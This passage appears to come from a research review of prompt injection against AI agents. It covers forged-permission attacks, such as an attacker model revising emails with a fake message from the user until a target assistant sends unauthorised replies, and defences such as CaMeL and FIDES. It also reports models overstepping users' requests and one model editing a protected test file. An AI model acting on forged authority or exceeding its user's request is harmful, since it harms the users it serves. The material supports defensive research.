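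An attacker who learns from failures raises the risk, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues depends on this. In the Gray Swan contest, however, the share of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant. Contestants as a group neither ran out of working attacks nor became much better at finding them. But they could switch between models and scenarios, so the average may hide both effects.

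An attack that succeeds at one company is also more likely to succeed at others that use the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families. Once someone has found such an attack, other companies can't rely on their low success rates, because the next attempt on them will use text that already works.

Defenders also learn from failed attempts. A thousand similar emails to one buyer may trigger the mail filter or lead someone to block the sender before the last one is sent. An attacker who can practise on their own copy of the same product does not face this limit, because they can fail in private and send the company only the version that works.

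### The dispute over 99 per cent

Willison's remark that 99 per cent is a failing grade in application security rests on the difference between accidents and attacks. Fires don't adapt to exploit a smoke alarm that fails 1 per cent of the time. But a filter that misses 1 per cent of attacks may miss the same ones every time, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it. Parameterised queries leave no such gap for SQL injection.

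The usual reply is that every control has a failure rate. Spam filters miss messages, locks can be picked, and staff approve payments they should have questioned, yet companies rely on all three because having none would be worse. Anthropic reasons this way when it compares auto mode with ordinary users who approve actions by hand. But in November 2025, in a passage that WorkOS quotes, it wrote that a 1 per cent attack success rate against its browser agent "still represents meaningful risk".

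The reply is right that requiring a tool to be perfect is not sensible, since that standard would also rule out email. A lower attack success rate is also valuable because it forces attackers to spend more effort and stops many of the careless ones. But comparison with other imperfect controls does not establish whether a given rate is low enough, because that depends on how many attempts the agent will face and how much damage each success can do.

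Suppose the purchasing assistant receives 200 hostile emails a year and the attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one hijacking in the year is 87 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it is 18 per cent. The manufacturer might accept an 18 per cent risk if the worst outcome were that a supplier saw a rival's quotation, but doing so would be reckless if the assistant could also approve payments.

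The reply's strongest point is that companies can combine imperfect controls. If two checks each miss 1 per cent of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. Similarly, multiplying Anthropic's 0.09 per cent rate for the unguarded models by the classifier's 7 per cent miss rate would give about 6 in 100,000. These results are correct only if an attack that gets past the first check is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

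Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks could get past the model and the detectors together, even with several guardrails in place. Those defences all checked text the attacker had written, so the attacker could revise it until it got past every one. The list of approved recipients described earlier would be a better second check, because its failures, such as an out-of-date entry, do not depend on the email's wording.

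## Whether an agent can tell a legitimate request from a false one

A list of approved recipients limits where an agent can send email, but not whether it has good reason to send it. The list would not stop an agent from acting on a supplier's false claim that the buyer's manager has approved a price increase. In their May 2026 paper, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their defence of the task claim on requests like this.

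The main example is an email requesting a travel refund that says the department head has approved it. The email contains no command to ignore earlier instructions. If the agent disregards the claim of approval, it will refuse refunds the head really did approve, but if it accepts the claim, it will pay anyone who makes it.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, the norms of the setting determine whether someone may share a piece of information. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow of information with five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend to anything an agent does at someone's request.

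| Parameter | What the agent has to establish | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | The employee named in the email, or an impostor |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | The holder of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The employee and the company |
| Information type | What the request is for | A payment |
| Transmission principle | What authorises the action | The department head's approval |

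On this account, a prompt injection gives the agent a false value for one of the parameters. Text that imitates a system message falsifies the sender, and an invented approval falsifies the transmission principle. Newer attacks then differ from older ones mainly in how plausible the false values are.

### The impossibility argument

The argument has three steps:

1. For any parameter, an attacker can supply a false value that would make the action proper if it were true.
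2. When the agent has to decide, it has no evidence that distinguishes the false value from a true one.
3. A policy of acting on such claims therefore carries out some attacks, and a policy of rejecting them blocks some legitimate requests.

Even an agent that gets all five parameters right must still judge whether the action is justified. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but an attacker could make up the same story to manipulate the agent by appealing to the user's interests.

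The paper presents this argument as informal, but an appendix proves a narrower version. The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent, including everything it has managed to check. In one, the head approved the refund. In the other, an attacker wrote the same email. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. Its chance of paying the attacker is *p* and its chance of refusing the genuine claim is 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. For example, an agent that pays 90 per cent of the time in such cases will pay 90 per cent of the attackers and refuse 10 per cent of the genuine claims.

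The proof is correct but conditional. It does not show that such a pair of situations exists in any particular company, or how often one would arise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge the first limit and argue that such pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

### Emails that differ in one clause

The paper's first experiment tests whether existing defences detect a false claim of permission. A language model wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, and the emails in each pair differed by only one clause. In one pair, a contracts officer sends a draft supplier agreement. One version adds that company policy has already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other adds only that an automated reply would be fine.

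They gave the emails to two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen email with the false claim higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The two versions had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59.

The test's design made it nearly impossible, because a false claim of permission can be worded exactly like a true one and the classifiers were not given the user's request. The result is good evidence against filters that check only the incoming email. A detector that also had the user's request might do much better.

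The next test added a user request, which either asked only for a summary or authorised replies. The agent also received one email and a tool for sending mail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained with SecAlign to resist prompt injections. The table gives the share of cases in which each model sent an email.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false authority | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, false authority |
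|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| With SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When the user asked only for a summary, the models should have sent no emails. Given a false claim of authority, the original model sent them in 54.0 per cent of cases, and the SecAlign version, which was trained to resist injections, did so in 88.2 per cent. The false claim added only 4.2 percentage points to the original model's rate and 3.1 to the SecAlign version's. The experiment therefore shows mainly that these two models overstepped the user's request, not that a lie about authority persuaded them.

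SecAlign training also made the model less likely to report cruder attacks. The researchers took 4,300 injections from a public contest, collected in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), and told both models to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but the original flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections and the SecAlign version 54.6 per cent. Shilov and colleagues saw a similar drop in reporting with their attention gates.

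### Forged permission

In the paper's adaptive attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote emails intended to make another copy of itself send a reply when the user had asked only for a summary. The attacker could read the target's instructions and claim that permission existed, but it could not give the target direct orders. After each failure, a judge model explained what had gone wrong and the attacker tried again, up to 15 times in each of three separate runs.

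The attack succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for the unrevised emails. Persistence explains only part of the difference, because the attacker's first email worked 61.4 per cent of the time.

In one case, a user called Michelle asks for a summary of messages about staff training. In the original email, a human resources officer writes that "David from Compliance" has authorised Michelle's assistant to confirm attendance. The model summarises the email, warns Michelle that she never gave such permission, and sends nothing. The attacker then adds a forged message from Michelle further down the thread. The first version of the forgery gets the model to offer to send a reply, while a vaguer second version makes the model more cautious. In the third, the forged Michelle mentions in passing that she has set up automatic handling of training confirmations, and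 the officer adds that other department heads have already replied. The model confirms her team's attendance and tells Michelle that it is following her earlier email.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent the best of these emails, unchanged, to three other models. The emails worked in 63.3 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro.

The set-up made the attack easier than it would be against many workplace agents. The target had instructions not to ask the user whether to send an email. Its only tool was for sending mail, so it could not search Michelle's sent folder for the message she had supposedly written. Any email it sent counted as a successful attack. Many of these emails were routine confirmations, and an agent might be more careful about a bank transfer.

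Persuasion without forgery was less reliable. When the attacker could use only arguments, such as the harm of a late reply, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate against GPT-5.2 was 79.0 per cent, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as exploratory because the attacker kept breaking its rules and inventing permission. They also told the target in this test to check with the user when it was unsure, which may partly explain the lower success rate against Sonnet.

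Newer models have done better against a simpler forgery. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three models software repairs that required editing a protected test file, then inserted a false message that someone in charge had authorised the edit. Claude Fable 5.1 never made the edit in 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made it in 2 of 18, both times with unrestricted editing tools, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made it once in 14 and then undid it. The samples are small, and the attacker did not revise the message. The models also had an explicit rule against the edit, whereas Michelle had never told her assistant not to send confirmations.

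### Confusion without an attacker

Agents can also misjudge permission when nobody is trying to deceive them, by treating approval for one task as approval for another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an outsider's email and asks for two things. One is an internal job that the user has authorised, such as updating a tracker. The other is a message to the outsider that the user has not approved, such as confirming a commitment to a vendor. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent.

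Most of these violations were easy to prevent. When the user added an instruction that external messages needed their approval, violations fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 and to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2. But the user has to think of the rule beforehand, and the agent has to stop for approval even when the message is harmless.

Agents also get better at telling proper requests from improper ones when they have seen what a user allows. In another 300 scenarios, a user let an agent handle certain requests from a colleague, who later asked for something outside those limits. With no earlier requests to learn from, the models carried out 29.9 to 36.2 per cent of the improper requests. After one to ten proper requests, the rate fell to 7.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 24.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. The models still carried out more than 90 per cent of proper requests.

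Some of the violations are debatable. In one scenario, a manager tells the agent it can "make or update tasks when Lena asks", and Lena later asks it to mark a task as high priority. The study counts this as outside the permission, although many managers would call it an update. Some of the measured failures may therefore reflect disagreement about what vague instructions mean, a problem human assistants also face.

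### False alarms on legitimate requests

A defence can also be too suspicious. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that estimate whether an agent's action depends more on the user's request or on outside text, and treat heavy dependence on outside text as a sign of attack.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The transfer now depends on a tool result, but the user still chose Alice. Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases like this by moving one necessary detail from the user's message to a legitimate tool result and leaving the action unchanged. The warning score shifted towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both models used to calculate it. On average, this harmless change affected the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying a stranger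 instead of Alice.

Such errors can make an agent much less useful. In one test, a monitor called AgentWatcher cut attack success from 16 per cent to zero, but the agent's rate of useful work also fell from 60 to 28 per cent. Another guardrail, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1 per cent of authorised actions and 36.3 per cent of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better in a live test with conflicting outside text, where it reduced unauthorised outcomes from 24.3 to 2.9 per cent.

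Many of these false alarms are avoidable, although they resemble the trade-off in the impossibility argument. The user's request named Alice, so the information needed to tell a proper transfer from an improper one was available. The guardrails checked where the details came from when they should have compared the recipient with the request.

### Checking a claim through another channel

The proof assumes that the agent sees the same evidence whether a claim is true or false. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a trustworthy check removes the problem for any claim it covers. If department heads record approvals in the company's expense system, the agent can look for the approval there and ignore the sentence in the email. The refund is therefore one of the easier cases. Shayoni and colleagues' gate for network changes worked this way.

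However, verifying a request takes more than verifying its sender. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) distinguishes between the identity of a sender, the evidence for a claim and the permission for an action. A digital signature might prove that an employee wrote the refund email without proving that the head approved the refund or has the authority to approve so large a sum.

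Boots tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two invented office tasks. Another agent, whose identity was always genuine, pressed the model to request actions its user had not authorised. When the other agent added that the model had already agreed to help, improper requests rose from 43.3 to 96.7 per cent, although the earlier agreement and the user's permissions were the same in both conditions. In a separate comparison, showing the model where each report came from raised violations from 47.5 to 76.25 per cent. Giving it a trusted check of the evidence and of what the user had permitted reduced them to 15 per cent, and the model completed all 80 legitimate tasks. Ordinary code outside the model blocked the remaining improper requests. One small model is weak evidence about leading commercial agents, but the experiment shows that checking permission can be far more useful than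 checking identity.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can invent new ones without limit. For example, no record exists to confirm that a client is impatient. A company can reduce the number of claims it has to take on trust by requiring a recorded approval for certain actions, as many finance departments do, but it can then no longer act on approvals given in person or over the phone for those actions.

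When no record can confirm a claim, the agent can ask the user. Michelle, for example, would know that she had not written the forged message. Asking delays a request instead of refusing it, which is usually a smaller loss. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list asking the user among the remedies, which is why they limit their conclusion to a "fully autonomous agent". But a user who has to answer 50 questions a day may start approving requests without reading them, and Anthropic's paid testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through.

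The weakness is structural, as defined here, when an agent's job requires it to act alone on claims it cannot check. Much of it is incidental for a refund assistant that has access to approval records and someone to ask.

### Fixed policies and unequal costs

The informal argument refers to a "fixed policy", but the proof also covers more flexible ones. The policy can use everything the agent has seen, including its memory and past dealings with the sender, and can act at random. If all of that information is the same for a legitimate request and a false one, the agent must behave the same way in both cases. A company can avoid this only by changing what the agent can observe, for example by adding a check after the first fraud.

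The proof treats the two kinds of error as equal, but a company doesn't have to. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 per cent of refund emails are false and that checking one costs £5 in staff time. Paying without checking loses 1 per cent of the refund on average, so checking is cheaper only for refunds above £500. If staff check only those, the agent will still make mistakes, but fewer expensive ones.

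Attackers can respond to such a rule by keeping their claims just under the limit. If they send enough to make 10 per cent of refund emails false, the break-even point falls to £50. The company therefore has to keep measuring the share of false claims and move the limit when it changes.

### The comparison with human clerks

The proof applies to people as well as language models. A clerk who receives the refund email and cannot check it will also pay some fraudsters or turn away some honest colleagues. The proof therefore cannot show that agents are less safe than people. Companies employ clerks knowing that some will fall for lies, so the practical question is whether an agent would be fooled more often or cause more harm when fooled.

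In OpenAI's March 2026 post, Shadwell and Spânu write that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Their example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, which looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It asked the reader to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to a supposed compliance system, and said the assistant had "full authorization" to do so. The attack worked on ChatGPT 50 per cent of the time in testing. The request fitted the job unusually well, because the user had asked the assistant to do deep research on the day's emails and check every source on the new employee process.

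OpenAI says filters usually miss such emails because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. The near-chance scores for Prompt Guard support this. OpenAI instead tries to limit the damage, as with the cap on a customer-service worker's refunds. For instance, ChatGPT has a safeguard against sending what it learned in a conversation to a third party without the user's consent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly describes a filter without limits on authority as treating the symptom.

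OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a human would have in the same job. This is a sensible minimum, but controls designed for people rely on human traits that agents don't share.

A cap of £50 per customer limits losses partly because a clerk can deal with only so many customers in a day. An agent might answer requests from 2,000 invented customers overnight and lose £100,000 without breaking the rule, so it also needs a cap on the total. Fogel, an OWASP researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, argues that monitoring must run as fast as the agents do because attacks can unfold in minutes or hours. Speed also helps the defender, since an agent can look up every approval, including the small ones that a busy clerk would accept without checking.

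People also stop when something feels wrong. In Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan compare a model with a worker at a drive-through restaurant. A worker who gets a strange request can say "let me ask my boss", but a model tends to decide on its own. They attribute this tendency to engineering and models' overconfidence to training choices. If they are right, both problems are fixable. They call prompt injection as a whole unsolvable at one point, but later write that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible.

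Schneier and Raghavan also claim that current models are far more gullible than people. They offer anecdotes, such as a restaurant's ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, but no test that gives models and people the same requests. People also fail badly, as in a case they recall where a caller pretended to be a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees.

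A story that fools one clerk may fail with another who is more suspicious or knows the department head. Copies of one agent don't differ in this way, and even different companies' models share weaknesses, as the emails written against Sonnet 4.6 showed.

Accountability also differs between clerks and agents. A clerk who pays a false claim may have to explain it to a manager, and one who helps the fraudster can go to prison. An agent has no job or liberty to lose, so a company cannot make it careful by threatening it, although nobody can bribe it either. The company bears the loss, and if the log records the agent's actions as an employee's, the company may blame that employee, who never saw the email.

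A clerk who has been fooled once will probably remember the trick and warn colleagues. A deployed model does not normally retrain itself after an attack, so the same email may work again the next day. Giving the agent a memory might help, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker could use early, harmless-looking exchanges to expand what the agent treats as permitted by its user. But once the company notices the fraud, it can require an approval record for every refund and apply the rule to all its agents that afternoon, much faster than it could retrain a thousand clerks.

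## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

A rule that every refund needs an approval record works even when the agent believes the fraudster's email, because ordinary code looks for the record. The strongest case against the structural view extends this idea to everything an agent does:

1. A hijacked model can do harm only through the tool calls that the application carries out and the text it shows to people.
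2. Ordinary code can record where the information behind each call came from.
3. Code can therefore block any call that an outsider's text should not have influenced, even if the text has fooled the model.
4. A company can then run a secure agent on a model that is easy to fool.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that careful design may keep a system secure "even if the underlying language model itself is vulnerable". They see little prospect of a model immune to prompt injection, because computer-vision researchers have tried for over a decade to stop altered images from fooling their models and have not succeeded.

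The case for these designs accepts that models can be deceived, and it defeats the structural view only if users can do without the calls the designs block. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and their designs deliberately stop agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks. Whether the cause is structural or fixable therefore depends on how much useful work each design blocks.

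### Dropping privileges to the writer's level

In the simplest design of this kind, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, a rule of thumb from Willison and Bista's exchange.

The false supplier in the purchasing example can email the buyer but cannot open the contracts or write in the buyer's name. Once the assistant has read the supplier's quotation, it may do no more than the supplier could. If it opened the contracts beforehand, it can still compare the prices and report to the buyer, but it cannot write back to the suppliers, which is also part of its job.

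To enforce the rule, code has to track who wrote everything the model has read. Information-flow control does this by labelling data by origin and secrecy and restricting where data with each label may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft researchers applied it to agents. An integrity label can list everyone who could have written a piece of data, and a confidentiality label can list everyone allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the new labels list everyone who could have written either piece, but only the readers allowed to see both.

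Suppose the buyer and supplier A may read the steel contract, and the buyer and supplier B may read the aluminium contract. A comparison of the two contracts may go only to the buyer. If the comparison also draws on a stranger's quotation, the stranger joins the list of possible writers, and the privilege-drop rule allows only actions the stranger could also take.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues use a simpler integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. An ordinary agent soon gets stuck under this scheme because the application sends the whole history to the model at every turn, so every tool call after one outside email is untrusted.

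### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which avoids this problem by using two models. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the task without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) explain that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program, which an interpreter made of ordinary code then runs. The interpreter attaches a record to each value showing where it came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy for that tool. A policy might require that the recipient of an email come from a trusted source. CaMeL calls the records capabilities, but they are tags on data, whereas Hardy's capabilities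 were permissions that a program held.

Suppose the buyer asks the purchasing assistant to compare the morning's steel quotations with the current terms and email back the result. A simplified version of the program might be:

```
quotes = search_mail("steel quotation", today)
offers = ask_reader(quotes, "supplier and price")
terms  = open_contracts("steel")
send_mail(buyer, compare(offers, terms))
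```

1. The privileged model writes this program from the buyer's request and the descriptions of the tools, before any supplier's text has arrived.
2. The interpreter fetches the quotations, including the hostile one, and records that they came from outsiders.
3. The quarantined model reads the quotations. The hidden passage may well fool it, but it can't open a contract or send an email. It can only return suppliers and prices, which may be false.
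4. The interpreter opens the steel contracts and records who may read them.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks that the recipient came from a trusted source and may read everything in the message. The buyer passes both checks.

The attacker wanted the assistant to send the contract terms to another address. The program contains no such step, and the quarantined model can't add one.

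Replying to the suppliers is harder. Their addresses come from the quotations, so a policy that requires trusted recipients blocks the replies unless the program looks the suppliers up in the company's own records. The buyer may also want to make a counter-offer just below a competitor's price. Human negotiators routinely use such knowledge, but a strict policy blocks the email because the price comes from a contract the supplier isn't allowed to read.

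### What the designs guarantee

CaMeL stops outside text from directly changing the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives that text. An attacker can't get around this by rewording the attack, so it is a much stronger assurance than a low attack success rate. But CaMeL's control over data depends on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for each tool, as Girrens and Wang point out.

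Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that secrets could escape CaMeL's tracking through the way its interpreter handles certain programs and at the interpreter's boundary with the untracked code around it. They note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and that its developers call such a proof a "crucial direction" for further work.

Costa and colleagues prove that their system has a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that moves directly from one place to another. Someone who could see which tools the agent called might still infer something about the secret data that influenced those choices.

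These designs also can't guarantee that the data is true. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice, and on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". An attacker has put a fraudulent bank account number on the invoice, so the agent follows exactly the steps the user wanted and pays the attacker. Tracking can stop the payment because the account number came from an outsider, but the number on a genuine invoice also comes from an outsider. The refund email raised the same problem, and here the company needs a supplier record to resolve it.

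### FIDES and the design patterns

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible than CaMeL. Its planner receives trusted data directly and placeholders for untrusted data. The planner can pass a placeholder to a tool without reading the data it stands for. It can also open the placeholder, but its later actions count as untrusted.

The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create the event if there is one. The quarantined model answers yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and the participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar without seeing them. A hostile email could still create a false meeting, but it could not make the agent send out a contract.

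Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, which cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They also tested an ordinary agent with and without the same kind of policy checks. These are the results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, when no attack was present:

| Setting | Tasks whose steps depend on data the agent finds | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
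|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. No attacks succeeded against either agent with checks in place, after the researchers excluded cases in which an injection only altered some text or did something the policy allowed.

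In every setting but travel, FIDES recovered some of the work that the ordinary agent lost to the checks. The ordinary agent lost no work to them in travel, where many tools could safely run on untrusted data, while GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Part of the lost work is therefore due to the model's lack of skill, and that part should shrink as models improve.

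The paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a catalogue of such designs. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper sets out six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile quotation can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, since the model doesn't read it |
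| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Give a false answer about itself |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another, without tools, reads | Supply a false value that the planner handles unseen |
| Code then execute | As above, with the plan written as a program (CaMeL's pattern) | The same |
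| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model answers | Not covered, since the pattern targets injections in the prompt |

A company can combine these designs. If the purchasing assistant reads each quotation in a separate model call, the false supplier can lie about its own price but can't alter a rival's.

Summers and colleagues object that these patterns limit agents to database queries that developers predicted. They propose having the database enforce the rules instead. Each row would carry a mark showing whether anyone had checked it, and the database would drop any result that depended on an unchecked row. The agent could then write any query. In early tests with a different rule, enforcement added almost no time to most queries. The method would be of little use to an assistant whose main job is to read unchecked email.

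### The cost in completed tasks

Several teams measured the drawbacks of such policies in 2026. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Girrens and Wang tested their own design, SPA, which fixes a complete plan in advance and keeps the labels on data it stores for later requests. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used one enforcement program, FORGE, to compare FIDES's policy with another policy based on where data came from.

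| Design | Tasks completed without the policy | Tasks completed with it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL (banking only) | about twice as many | 37.5% | 0% of the runs that finished |
| SPA | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0% |
| FORGE, FIDES's policy | 83.7% | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, origin policy | 83.7% | 62.5% | 0.9% |

In the two FORGE rows, the baseline agent already had one of AgentDojo's built-in defences, and 14.1 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. The origin policy blocked nearly as many attacks as FIDES's policy and let the agent do almost twice as much work.

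Other measurements of CaMeL are similar. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29.97 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and stopped every attack, using 6.09 million tokens compared with 3.25 million for the paper's own design. Garby and colleagues cite another team's finding that CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks. All of these researchers were promoting rival designs, so they had no reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss in task completion lower, at up to 30 per cent, citing the original papers on CaMeL and FIDES.

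Planning before reading provides much of the protection, with fewer drawbacks than the policies. Garby and colleagues divided AgentDojo's 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to defeat it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed through the planned calls. Even with its policies off, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 attempts at these harder attacks on one model. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and an attacker who could guess the plan would target the data passing through it.

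Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, argue that the usual comparison between a protected agent that works alone and an unprotected one that can do anything without asking is unfair. Many real agents need a person's approval before any consequential action, so the team counted the tasks that each agent could finish without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3 per cent of tasks. Adding labels, so that it asked only when an action broke the policy, raised this to 35.5 per cent. FIDES finished 50.1 per cent, and the team's new design, Prudentia, finished 59.1 per cent.

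Prudentia shows the planner the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan that complies. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole document, so an email containing ten jobs requires one answer instead of ten. However, a user who vouches for a hostile email has approved everything in it.

Whether protection reduces or increases what an agent can do therefore depends on what the company would do without it. Information-flow control lets the purchasing assistant do more on its own if staff would otherwise have to approve every email it sends. If the company would otherwise let the assistant send emails freely, the losses in the table are a better guide to the effect of protection.

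Better tracking could reduce those losses. Cautious systems give a tool call the labels of everything the model has read, even text that had no effect on the call. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each call and drops the other labels. In its main AgentDojo test, it removed more unnecessary labels than any of the seven methods it was compared with, although its lead over one was not statistically significant. No attack in that test got past the integrity policy. However, security then depends partly on an estimate, which an adaptive attacker could try to distort.

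### Tasks whose next step depends on a document

On some tasks, these designs reduce performance very little, if at all. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses imitations of the websites GitLab and Reddit. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, which it can do without acting on what strangers have written there. Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for any approvals. With GPT-4o, it completed 75.0 per cent of the GitLab tasks, while the ordinary agent, often confused by the injected text, completed 64.6 per cent.

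The losses are concentrated in tasks where the agent must read something to determine what to do. Kolluri and colleagues note that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. The plan is a program that can contain branches, but the planner has to write them before seeing the document. This works for "if the price is below £500, file the quotation" but fails for "do whatever this email asks".

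FIDES lets the planner read the document, but the policy then blocks consequential actions. Costa and colleagues found that this accounted for many of the failures in banking, where tasks often told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. They regard these failures as intended, though the user's task, such as paying a bill, is left undone.

Garby and colleagues tested a design that permits such tasks. Their agent is backed by machine-checked proofs and lets a plan explicitly mark untrusted data as trusted, which they call endorsement. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocked this attack but could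 no longer do the task when the file was genuine.

CaMeL failed on a similar task when its policies were turned off. The task required following a file's instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program that would carry out any tool call the file described. The file's author then controlled the agent, even though the planner had never read the file.

Garby and colleagues conclude that such cases are the limit of information-flow defences in general, because several independent systems fail on them or exclude them. This fits Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument, since a genuine file and a forged one can look the same and carry the same label.

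### Controls in existing products

Products more often restrict where data can go. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes one such control in ChatGPT. If an attacker tricks the model into requesting a web address that contains a secret, the site's owner can read the secret in the server's log. A list of trusted sites is not enough to prevent this, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

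OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. ChatGPT can open it automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web. Otherwise ChatGPT has to try another site or show the user a warning. The check is meant to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

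Rules like this need careful design. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had found a gap in the rule limiting which links Claude could fetch. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

Lockdown Mode goes further with its limits on network requests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes OpenAI as saying the mode is meant to prevent "the final stage of data exfiltration". According to OpenAI, it does not stop injections from appearing in what ChatGPT reads, and an injection in a file or a saved web page could still make an answer wrong. OpenAI began rolling the mode out to personal and self-service business accounts in June 2026.

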